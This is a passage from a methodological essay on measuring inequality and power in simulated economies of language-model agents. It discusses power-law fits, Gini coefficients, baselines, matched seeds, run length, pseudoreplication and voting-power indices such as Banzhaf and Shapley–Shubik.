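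These exponents do not measure how work is divided among agents, since a cascade of 1,000 steps could come from one agent or from 500 agents with two steps each. The paper measures the division of work separately. In the largest teams, the Gini coefficient of agents' effort is 0.39 and the top tenth of agents do 29 per cent of the work. If effort followed a power law with the cascades' exponent of 2.22, these values would be 0.69 and 66 per cent. Even random exchange would give higher values (0.5 and 33 per cent) than those measured, so "elites" is a strong word for these agents.

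The fits themselves have problems. The exponents are between 2 and 3 for the pooled data, but they vary from 1.82 to 3.07 across individual combinations of task and team structure. The cutoff scale x_c in those combinations is between 4 and 61. For merges in question-answering teams arranged in a chain, x_c is 4, while the pooled fit for merges starts at 3, so a power law could hold over hardly any range.

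Some kind of cutoff is needed. A pure power law with the exponent for contradictions would put more than a thousand of the 56,200 fitted values above 83, and none was that large. But the cutoff that Venkatesh and Cui fitted to cascades is much too low for the largest ones. For teams running on GPT-4o-mini, it is 57 steps. With 123,400 cascades in the tail, the formula then predicts a largest cascade of just over 300 steps, whereas a pure power law would predict more than 100,000. The actual maximum was 1,320. The tail contains 1,203 different sizes between 8 and 1,320, so at least 710 cascades had more than 500 steps, while the formula predicts far fewer than one.

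Pooling small and large teams may be the cause. If their cutoffs differ, the combined data need not follow a truncated power law with any single cutoff. The growth of the largest cascade supports this explanation. Venkatesh and Cui found that its size rises with the number of agents to the power 0.85, close to the 0.82 they predicted from the exponent for a pure power law. Under a pure power law, 64 times as many cascades would make the largest about 30 times as big, but with a fixed cutoff of 57 it would only about double.

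The paper gives KS distances of 0.035 to 0.051 but no p-values. If a curve is fixed in advance, chance produces a distance above 1.36/√n only 5 per cent of the time, and the reported distances are 7 to 13 times that threshold. The threshold is lower when the curve is fitted to the same data, so Goldstein, Morris and Yen simulated thousands of fitted power laws to make a new table of thresholds in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. Events in the same run are not independent, which raises the threshold, but probably not sevenfold. The formula may still describe ordinary cascades usefully, since it misstates the cumulative share by at most about 5 percentage points.

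### Who does the work in those teams

Venkatesh and Cui report the concentration of effort in teams of different sizes. They give the effective number of agents as a fraction of team size, and the table shows this fraction converted to a count.

| Agents | Gini coefficient | Effective number of agents | Top 10% | "Top-1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 26 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
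| 128 | 0.31 | 93 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 328 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The paper does not define "Top-1". It cannot be the busiest agent's share of the work, because the busiest of eight agents must do at least an eighth, or 0.125. The paper's notation elsewhere suggests the top 1 per cent, but that does not fit either. One per cent of eight agents is less than one agent. Rounding up to one would give 0.17, the same as the "Top 10%" column, and taking a proportional slice of that agent's work would give 0.017.

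If the column shows the leading agent's excess over an equal share, the first row fits, since 0.17 − 0.125 = 0.045. But in the last row, one of the 512 agents would then do over 11 per cent of the work, and the effective number of agents, calculated from the Herfindahl index, would be at most about 73. The published ratio gives 328, which is too high even if the top 1 per cent of agents did that 11 per cent between them, since the limit would then be about 255. No reading of the column makes the whole table consistent under the Herfindahl formula, so the column is best ignored.

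The rise in the Gini coefficient is easier to interpret, though its cause is uncertain. Adjusting for group size makes little difference, since the coefficient then rises from 0.23 to 0.39 instead of from 0.20 to 0.39. However, slightly under a fifth of agents in the largest teams were idle. If the coefficient includes them as zeros, the rule for agents with nothing gives about 0.24 among the agents that did some work, hardly more than in a team of eight. Idleness is probably not the whole explanation, because the paper also reports that the top tenth of active agents take a growing share as teams get larger.

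### Moltbook's infinite mean

Holtz fitted a power law to the posts and comments of 6,159 accounts on Moltbook and obtained a density exponent of 1.70. This means a = 0.70, so the distribution's mean is infinite and the formula for the Gini coefficient gives 2.5, which is impossible. In a sample from such a distribution, the coefficient is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the sample grows. Placing accounts at evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution gives about 0.83 for 100 accounts, 0.94 for 1,000 and 0.97 for 6,159. Two samples of different sizes from the same platform would therefore have different coefficients even if the accounts' behavior had not changed.

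Activity on Moltbook cannot follow this formula across its whole range. If the formula held from one action upwards, the busiest account should have had roughly 150,000 posts and comments, but all the accounts together had 128,906. Holtz's directly calculated coefficient, 0.839, is also well below 0.97. Holtz calls the power law approximate. The infinite mean is better understood as a property of the formula than of the platform, because time and posting limits restrict what any account can do. A truncated power law or a log-normal would have a finite mean and might fit equally well.

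### What 20 to 100 agents can show

Most simulated economies are far smaller than Moltbook. Clauset and colleagues suggest having at least 50 values above the cutoff to estimate the exponent reliably, and about 1,000 to locate a cutoff that is hard to see. With 100 values or fewer, their goodness-of-fit test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. Passing the test in a simulation of 100 agents is therefore almost no evidence that wealth follows a power law.

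Estimates of the exponent are also imprecise. Suppose that the true value of a is 1.16 and that every agent is above the cutoff. The standard error is 0.26 with 20 agents and 0.12 with 100, so 95 per cent of estimates would fall between about 0.65 and 1.67 with 20 agents and between about 0.93 and 1.39 with 100. The upper ends of these ranges imply Gini coefficients of 0.43 and 0.56, while the lower ends imply an infinite mean. Calculating the sample's own Gini coefficient doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution, and neither does listing the balances in order of size, which takes up little space for 100 agents.

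Fifty runs with 20 agents each supply 1,000 balances, enough to tell whether ordinary holdings look exponential or log-normal. But if the total is fixed, no agent can hold more than 20 times the mean, so more runs give no information about larger fortunes. The balances within a run also depend on one another, because one agent's gain is another's loss. The artificial data in the goodness-of-fit test should therefore consist of whole simulated runs instead of independent draws.

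Data from a small society can still rule out a thin tail. If one of 100 agents holds 15 times the mean wealth, random exchange is a very poor explanation, because it would produce a holding that large in fewer than one snapshot in 30,000. Determining whether the tail is a power law or a log-normal would take many more agents.

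## Choosing a baseline and a run length

A single value of an index does not show why holdings are unequal, so a researcher also needs a baseline, which is the value the index would have had without the cause under study. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations with at most ten agents, treats a Gini coefficient above 0.60 as substantial concentration, and one below 0.40 as a sign of a well-functioning economy if the agents also trade briskly. But random exchange between identical agents gives 0.5, and in one simulated town the coefficient was about 0.67 before the agents had done anything.

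### The starting distribution

Regmi and colleagues built that town from map data as a copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. It has 762 businesses and 100 language-model agents, each with a wallet and a bank account. The agents choose among 19 actions, such as starting a shift, buying food or paying another agent. Some own businesses and can set prices. The software records every transaction. Of the 91 runs, 86 lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26.

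After two weeks, the Gini coefficient of the agents' money averaged 0.672 over nine runs under ordinary conditions. In the 26-week run, the coefficient rose only slightly during the first two weeks, so nearly all of the inequality came from the balances the researchers handed out at the start. The two-week figure alone would wrongly suggest that the agents built a very unequal economy.

The coefficient could also stay the same while rich and poor agents changed places. Spearman's rank correlation detects this. If agent i's rank changes by dᵢ places between the start and the end, and no agents tie, then

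ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 if every agent keeps its rank, about 0 if the final ranking is unrelated to the first, and −1 if the order reverses. If the poorest and richest of the five agents with 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 units swap balances, the Gini coefficient is still 0.36, but ρ is −0.6.

Quintile mobility is the share of agents that end in a different fifth of the ranking from the one they started in. It would be 80 per cent if the final ranks were random, because one agent in five would land in its original fifth by chance. The measure is easy to explain, but it counts a move of one place across a boundary the same as a rise from the bottom to the top.

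| Run length | Runs | Rank correlation with the start | Typical change in rank | Agents in a different fifth | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 8 places | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 17 places | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 20 places | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |
| Random reshuffle | – | 0 | 41 places | 80% | unchanged | unchanged |

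The typical change is the root mean square of dᵢ, which can be calculated from the correlation. After two weeks the average agent had hardly moved, so ranking the agents by wealth would mostly reproduce the ranking of their endowments.

### Money held by firms

The Pokhara coefficient covers only the agents' wallets and bank accounts. Money that agents or tourists spend in a shop goes into the firm's own cash and bank balance, which Regmi and colleagues report separately.

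This choice affects their experiment with tourism. Raising the number of tourists twelvefold increased firms' revenue from about 289,000 to 1.34 million rupees per run, but wages by only 3 per cent. The agents' Gini coefficient was 0.671 with both the fewest and the most tourists, and it could hardly have changed, because the extra million rupees stayed with the firms. Regmi and colleagues write that gains concentrate at owners, but the money did not reach the owners' personal balances either.

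Firms probably hold more wealth than all the agents combined. If the agents' balances are roughly log-normal, their median of about 24,000 rupees and their Gini coefficient imply a total of about 6 million. The firms' reported wealth is 9.8 million with the fewest tourists and 14.9 million with the most. The difference between these two figures is five times the extra revenue, so they must include something besides unspent revenue.

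### Random and rule-based agents

A researcher can measure how much inequality the rules of an economy produce on their own by replacing the language model with a simple program and keeping everything else the same. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025), for example, compares language-model households in a tax simulation with households that act at random and households that follow an economic formula. The Pokhara study has no such comparison, so agents that shopped and worked at random might also have lowered the coefficient from 0.67 to 0.64.

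The choice of baseline program matters, as Amar (2026) found in *MANGO Arena*. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, and each orders stock from the next. The outcome is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, rather than an inequality index. With GPT-6 Luna agents, this ratio was 17 at the factory. A program that simply passes on each order it receives scored 0.9, and a textbook restocking rule scored 33. Luna's orders were far more erratic than necessary when compared with the first program, but steadier than those of the standard restocking rule.

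A program also returns an answer every time. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. In a simulated economy, the same mistake would make an agent look idle or thrifty when its call had failed.

Language-model agents sometimes produce nearly the same results as rule-based agents. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares them in ten classic simulations, including Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Its consistency score is 1 when a run's outcomes equal the average of ten rule-based runs. Individual rule-based runs scored 0.911 on average, because chance makes them differ. Runs with three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. The models had the same observations and few actions as the rules, which probably left them little room to behave differently.

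The reverse experiment keeps the agents and changes the rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) does this with markets of four buyers and four sellers, whose private values and costs are the same in every condition. In one version the sellers post prices and the buyers accept or pass, and in another the buyers make the offers. If buyers' share of the gains differs between these versions by more than chance would explain, the trading rules caused the difference.

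### Matched seeds

Chance can hide a real effect when only a few runs are available. One remedy is to run both versions of an economy with the same seeds, so that each pair of runs has the same starting conditions and random events. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2rσ₁σ₀) ÷ n,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the index across seeds in the two versions and r is the correlation between their results. Unrelated seeds make r zero. Matching therefore helps if seeds that produce high inequality in one version also do so in the other, and it hurts if r is negative.

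Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested whether running a simulation on the same random seeds with and without a policy gives a more precise estimate of the policy's effect. In a tax simulation with 100 households and no language models, adding a universal basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039 across 22 seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with matched seeds and −0.097 to 0.018 without matching. Getting an interval as narrow from unrelated seeds would take about 20 times as many runs.

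Two runs with the same seed may not stay matched. As *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains, most programs take random numbers from one long sequence. If a new tax makes one agent use an extra number, every later event gets a different number than in the other run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that a shared seed often produces only weak correlation for general agent-based models. The solution is to tie each random number to a particular agent, decision and time.

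Language models add randomness that the simulation's seed may not control. Amar reran games with identical seeds, prompts and settings, and the supplier's ratio in one of them went from 8 to 134 although no calls had failed. Setting a seed for the model itself may not remove this randomness. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can give different answers to the same seeded request when it processes requests in batches.

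Regmi and colleagues ran their models on vLLM, so matching the seeds could not guarantee that agents would make the same choices. Matching was still useful because the starting balances largely determined the outcome over two weeks. They also ran a placebo test with six seeds, changing only how the world assigned agents to places, and the Gini coefficient differed by 0.1 per cent. But two of the test's eight outcomes, the number of actions and the failure rate of economic actions, had p-values of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. A p-value of 0.031 elsewhere in the study is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

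### A different language model

Regmi and colleagues then replaced the town's usual model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of two-week runs. All eight outcomes changed, each with a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine pairs. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8 per cent, to about 0.71, median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and the share of agents that changed fifths rose from about 21 to 34 per cent. The rise in the Gini coefficient was larger than its fall over the whole 26-week run.

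Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. The coefficient rose by 0.4 per cent (p = 0.56) and median wealth fell by 4.1 per cent (p = 0.16). With only six pairs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

Gpt-oss needed twice the output limit and several technical fixes before it could use the town's actions, and its economic actions still failed about twice as often as Qwen's. Some of the additional inequality may therefore come from failed attempts to work or trade rather than from differences in the models' economic choices. A third model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, could not finish a run.

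Other simulations are less sensitive to the model. The three models in *SocioVerse2* differed by only 0.015 on its consistency score. *Eco3S* (2026) found similar trends across several larger models in a simulated society, although a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced noticeably more rebellions. Both Pokhara models are also fairly small, and it is unclear whether stronger ones would agree more closely.

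### How long to run

Comparing agents' holdings with their income gives a rough idea of how long a run should be. In Pokhara, the agents earned an average of about 2,600 rupees each in two weeks, while the median agent held about 24,000. At that rate, an agent would need about 18 weeks to earn the median balance, so a two-week run could hardly have changed the agents' ranking by holdings much, however they behaved.

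The agents also spent little of what they had. In nine of the runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents after one simulated day and used the other 80 for comparison. Thirteen days later, 96.7 per cent of the wealth difference created by the grant remained. The recipients had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall, but those estimates usually cover months, so the shorter period may explain part of the gap.

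Every 12-week run had a lower rank correlation than every two-week run. With four runs against nine, chance would produce this separation once in 715 times. But rank correlation falls over time in almost any economy with some randomness, so how fast it falls is more informative than the fact that it falls.

In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to about 0.641 by week 10 and then stayed near 0.643. This plateau could be the economy's natural level, or it could still reflect the starting balances, since the final ranking had a correlation of 0.752 with the first. A run that began with equal balances would help distinguish the two. If its coefficient rose towards 0.64, the starting balances would no longer matter, as Izquierdo and colleagues proved for Sugarscape. Regmi and colleagues did not try this, and a single run cannot show how much the coefficient's path varies between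 runs.

A short run can also make a difference in speed look like a difference in outcome. In one of the *SocioVerse2* tests, agents that received only simple statistics about their neighbours finished segregating by step 12, while agents whose prompts also mentioned moving costs and patience reached the same pattern at step 18. Plotting the index over time would show that both groups reached the same pattern, but a single measurement at step 12 would not.

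### When popularity feeds on itself

An experiment on popularity shows how the choice of baseline can change the interpretation of an index. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The Gini coefficient here measures how unequally recommendations are distributed among songs, not how unequally wealth is distributed among agents.

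For each of 13 language models, the experiment had one world where agents saw no earlier recommendations, eight where they saw recommendation counts (weak influence), and eight where the list was also sorted by popularity (strong influence). The mean coefficient was 0.446 without influence, 0.706 with weak influence and 0.794 with strong influence.

The world without influence had 1,440 agents and the others had 720 each. Chance makes counts more unequal when there are fewer agents. If the songs were equally appealing and every agent recommended all four of its choices, the coefficient would be about 0.33 after 30 agents and 0.07 after 720. Hashemi and colleagues therefore averaged the coefficient over 1,000 samples of 720 agents from the larger world. They sampled with replacement, which adds a little noise, so the baseline is, if anything, slightly too high and the effect of influence slightly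 understated.

| | Gini coefficient without influence | Increase with weak influence | Increase with strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |

The human figures come from Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people listened to songs and could download them. Reasoning models had higher coefficients than people in every condition, but influence raised their coefficients by less. That comparison depends on how one uses the baseline, because reasoning models started much closer than people did to the highest possible value, which is 0.979 for 48 songs. Weak influence took them 29 per cent of the way from their baseline to that maximum, compared with 19 per cent for people.

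The Gini coefficient also does not measure which songs became popular, so two worlds could have similar coefficients but different hits. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is more than an average song's entire share (2.1%). Without influence, the difference between two groups of the same size was 0.3 points. Strengthening the influence did not significantly raise the Gini coefficient across the 13 models, but it made the outcome less predictable in 12 of them.

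With Gemma 3 4B agents under strong influence, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with their shares among the 690 later agents. Those later agents mostly repeated the early agents' chance choices, so they added little information about which songs the model prefers.

### Counting runs instead of agents

Each run produces one Gini coefficient, however many agents it contains. Treating agents in the same run as independent repetitions is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is still one experiment. Calculating the uncertainty across runs, using a single number from each, avoids this mistake.

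Suppose five runs with different seeds end with Gini coefficients of 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. Their mean is 0.67 and their standard deviation, dividing by n − 1, is 0.051. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is 0.67 ± 2.78 × 0.051/√5, or 0.61 to 0.73, where 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for five runs. With so few runs, it is best to report all five values as well. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses the same kind of interval, at the 99 per cent level, for 30 runs of a simulated forum.

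Repeated runs are needed to measure how much the coefficient would change if the same platform started again. Resampling the agents within one run, as Lei and Lei did for AITRAP, cannot measure this.

Pseudoreplication exaggerates the evidence more when agents in the same run become more similar. For an average over m agents per run, the number of agents overstates the number of independent observations by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where c is the correlation between agents in the same run. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated c from the personality questionnaires of eight copies of one model that had talked for 30 rounds. Its highest estimate, 0.129, gives a factor of about 1.9, so the eight agents were worth about four independent observations. With the same correlation, 100 agents would be worth only about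 seven. But the paper's lowest estimate was slightly negative, and correlations in wealth could be quite different.

Hashemi and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by reporting correlations across songs' market shares without significance tests. Eight worlds with 48 songs each give 384 shares, but these aren't independent, because the shares in each world add up to 1 and every song appears eight times.

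The number of runs also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. The table gives the lowest possible two-sided p-value for two common exact tests, the signed-rank test for matched seeds and the permutation test for unmatched seeds.

| Runs per condition | Matched seeds | Unrelated seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

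Neither test can reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold with three runs per condition or with five matched pairs. Results from three seeds can also be misleading. In one set of Amar's games with Luna agents, a fire at the supplier's plant appeared to make the factory's orders about six times as erratic. In another set with the same three seeds, the fire appeared to make almost no difference, although failed calls affected some of that set's games without a fire.

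## Why equal holdings do not mean equal power

A good baseline and enough runs make an inequality index more reliable, but the index still uses only the amounts agents hold. It does not account for who moves last, who sets the agenda, what each agent knows, who can refuse to trade or who can change the rules. Any of these can let one agent decide what the others get, even when all agents hold equal amounts.

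In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep right anyway. Dahl measured power as the change A makes in the probability that B does something. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance when the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over that choice is 0.98, even though nobody's wealth has changed.

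Dahl also separated the amount of power from its base, meaning everything that A could use to influence B, such as money, a veto or personal charm. He called the base "inert, passive" because it has no effect until A exploits it. An agent's holdings are one of many possible bases. A ledger of holdings leaves out the others and does not show whether an agent can use what it holds.

### Moves, agendas, information and rules

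Suppose two agents have 20 credits each and play a game in which both pick red or blue. If the colours match, the first agent wins 10 credits from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 10 from the first. When they choose at the same moment, each can protect itself by choosing at random, and neither has an advantage. If the rules let one agent see the other's choice before making its own, that agent wins every round and has all 40 credits after two. Before the first round, the Gini coefficient is 0 under both sets of rules. (Moving last is not always better. An agent that can only accept or refuse a final offer also moves last, and it may have to settle for very little.)

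An agent that controls the agenda can decide the outcome even when all agents have equal votes. Suppose three agents with one vote each must choose among projects X, Y and Z. The first agent ranks them X, Y, Z; the second ranks them Y, Z, X; and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. In votes between two projects, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. If the first agent sets the order, it can put Y against Z, which Y wins, and then Y against X, which X, its favourite, wins. The second or third agent could get its own favourite by choosing a different order.

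The first agent keeps this power even if the others look ahead. It can still get X by starting with a vote between X and Z, with the winner to face Y. The third agent will see that this first vote is really a choice between X and Y, so it will vote for X although it prefers Z.

Agenda-setters can also be hard to spot. In an example of Dahl's, the head of a company's sales department suggests every new policy to the president, who then announces it, and the top officials comply at once. Someone reading only a log of the announcements and responses would wrongly conclude that the president was in charge.

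An agent that knows something the others need can tell them, stay silent or mislead them. Suppose two agents have equal recorded holdings of 20 units of energy each, but only one knows which of ten distant cells contains food. If the other has only enough energy to reach one cell, its survival depends largely on what the first agent chooses to tell it.

The power to change the rules can include all the others, since an agent with this power can reorder the turns, rewrite the agenda or restrict what others see. Even a small rule change can have a large effect, as the voting examples below show.

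### Refusing to trade

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explains power through need. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and it shrinks if B can get the same thing elsewhere. In symbols,

P(A over B) = D(B on A).

Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmate. They depend on each other equally and take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now depends less on B, who still depends on A as much as before. Emerson predicts that A will slowly dominate, because B will agree more often to avoid losing A's company.

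Agents in a simulated market can have equal holdings but unequal power. Suppose A and B have 20 credits each, and each makes something the other needs. If another trader arrives who deals only with A, A can now refuse B, even though neither balance has changed. The newcomer also depends on A, so A has an advantage over both partners. B and the newcomer could remove that advantage by trading with each other, or reduce it by bargaining with A as a group.

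Trade totals don't show such shifts either. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a country that used to split its trade between two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may be about the same, but the remaining partner can do it far more harm by withdrawing.

Two features of Emerson's theory make power difficult to summarize in a single index. First, equal power is different from no power. When two agents depend on each other equally, neither dominates, but each has great power over the other if they could not survive without each other and almost none if they hardly need each other. Second, power belongs to a relation, so one agent may dominate a second and submit to a third. Emerson notes that such relations often fail to form a consistent ranking. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, no list with one power score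 per agent can describe the situation, and an index such as the Gini coefficient is calculated from such a list.

In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Cook and Emerson tested the theory in laboratory networks where people bargained with one another. People in stronger positions used their power without knowing what position they occupied or how much power it gave them. A language-model agent's written reasoning may likewise never mention an advantage that affects its trades. Cook and Emerson also found that people used their power less when they were concerned about fairness and when they had formed commitments to particular partners, so the terms of the trades would have understated the power of some positions.

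Later experiments followed up both findings. In *Social Exchange Networks*, Neuhofer (2016) distinguishes three lines of research: one on power and network structure, one on reciprocity, emotions and cohesion, and one that draws on game theory.

### Counting votes that matter

Dahl doubted that anyone could compare two people's power in general. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from parking too long. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power, because they influenced different people to do different things. Voting avoids this difficulty because every voter is trying to influence the same decision.

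Suppose agents vote yes or no on a proposal, each with a fixed number of votes, and the proposal passes if the yes votes reach a quota. A coalition is any set of agents that vote yes together, and it wins if it reaches the quota. An agent is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions to which each agent is critical, and divides by the total for all agents:

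βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ Σ ηⱼ,

where ηᵢ is agent i's count. John Banzhaf introduced it in a 1965 article, which, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, used the index to show that weighted voting on a county board in New York was unfair.

Suppose three agents hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The agent with 50 votes can win with either or both of the others, but the other two have only 50 votes together and lose without it. The largest agent is therefore critical to all three winning coalitions, meaning that each would lose if it left. Each of the others is critical only when it is the largest agent's sole partner, because when all three vote yes, either one could leave and the coalition would still win. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the agent with 49 votes has no more power than the agent with one.

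The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, instead imagines the agents joining a coalition one at a time. The agent whose votes bring the coalition to the quota is pivotal, and an agent's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. For n agents,

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!,

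where the sum runs over every losing coalition that would win if i joined, and s is the number of agents in that coalition. In the same example, the agent with 50 votes is pivotal whenever it joins second or third. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The table shows both indices for five small societies in which each agent has one vote per unit it holds. A decision passes with more than half of the votes.

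| Holdings | Rule | Banzhaf shares | Shapley–Shubik shares | Gini of holdings | Gini of Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | Quota of 51 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | Majority | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5 | Majority | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| Five agents with 20 each | Majority | 1/5 each | 1/5 each | 0 | 0 |
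| Five agents with 20 each | Majority, and one agent has a veto | 11/23 for the veto holder, 3/23 for each other agent | 3/5 and 1/10 each | 0 | 0.28 |

The two four-agent societies have the same Gini coefficient of holdings. In the first, the agent with 5 units is a dictator, so it can pass a proposal alone and no proposal can pass without it. In the second, the two large holders can pass a proposal together, or either can pass one with both small holders. Each small holder has 6 per cent of the units and 17 per cent of the power.

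The last two rows have identical ledgers. With the veto, a winning coalition needs the veto holder and at least two of the other four agents. There are 11 such coalitions, and the veto holder is critical to all of them. Each of the other agents is critical only in the three winning coalitions where it is one of exactly three members, so agents are critical 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 times in total.

A veto lets its holder block any proposal, but the holder still needs two allies to pass one. If every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, adding the veto lowers the chance that a proposal passes from 50 to 34 per cent.

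Small changes in the quota also redistribute power. If the quota for the agents with 50, 49 and 1 votes rises from 51 to 52, the smallest agent loses all its power and the other two have half each. At a quota of 100, every agent can block every proposal, so each has a third of the power. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, studies this effect in the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, where 191 countries have votes that depend largely on their financial contributions. The board usually decides by simple majority but requires 85 per cent of the votes for some major issues. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for quotas from 50 to 87 per cent and found that countries' power matches their votes most closely at 58 or 59 per cent.

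### When the two voting indices disagree

In small examples, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices usually give similar results, but they can differ widely when one large holder faces many small ones. Petróczy considers a voter with 20 per cent of the votes and 200 others who split the rest equally. Under majority rule, the large voter has 97.7 per cent of the power by the Banzhaf index and 24.9 per cent by the Shapley–Shubik index. The Gini coefficient of the votes is only about 0.20.

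The gap comes from different assumptions about how people vote. The Banzhaf index counts all coalitions equally, which is like having every voter toss a coin. With 200 small voters, the share voting yes is almost always close to half, so the proposal has about 40 per cent of the total votes before the large voter decides. The large voter's 20 per cent then settles the result. In the Shapley–Shubik index, the large voter is equally likely to join at any point in the order. It is pivotal if the small voters ahead of it have between 30 and 50 per cent of the total votes. The small voters have 80 per cent, so this happens about a quarter of the time.

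Neither assumption necessarily holds in a simulation. If the small voters are agents running on the same language model, they may react to a proposal in the same way and could easily outvote the large holder together. If they disagree for unrelated reasons, the Banzhaf index is more accurate. Petróczy prefers it for the IMF, citing evidence that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the influence of the largest member in bodies with a few large holders and many small ones. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, argue that no single index suits every case.

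Their own index allows for voters that belong to lasting alliances, which simple counts leave out. For example, if five equal holders vote separately under majority rule, each has a fifth of the power. If one operator runs three of them and makes them vote together, those three decide everything and the other two have no power. The list of holdings is the same in both cases.

### Large holdings with little influence

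The opposite gap, in which an agent holds a lot but decides little, is also common in voting. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues give the example of three voters with 4, 2 and 1 votes under majority rule. The first is a dictator, so the other two have no power even though they together hold 43 per cent of the votes. In a two-agent society with votes split 51–49, the poorer agent likewise has no say.

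Even a voter whose opponents are divided can be powerless. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of what became the European Union, while the other five members had two or four each. A proposal needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. As Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out, Luxembourg would have gained power if another country with one vote had joined, because the two together could have raised a total of 10 to 12. Luxembourg's share of the votes would also have fallen.

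Outside voting, a rich agent can depend heavily on a poor one. Suppose a trader with 1,000 credits must buy energy every round from a seller with 10 credits, and no other agent sells any. If the seller has plenty of other customers, it loses almost nothing by refusing the trader, but the trader cannot survive a refusal. The trader's wealth would give it influence only if the seller wanted more money than its other customers could provide. Emerson excluded wealth from the general theory because a possession that matters in one relation may be useless in the next.

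### Control through chains of ownership

When companies own shares in other companies, an investor can control much more wealth than they own. Suppose an investor owns 51 per cent of firm A, A owns 51 per cent of firm B, and B owns 51 per cent of firm C. If owners vote by share and the majority decides, the investor controls all three firms. But the investor's share of C's value is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent, and the other 87 per cent belongs to minority shareholders who can be outvoted.

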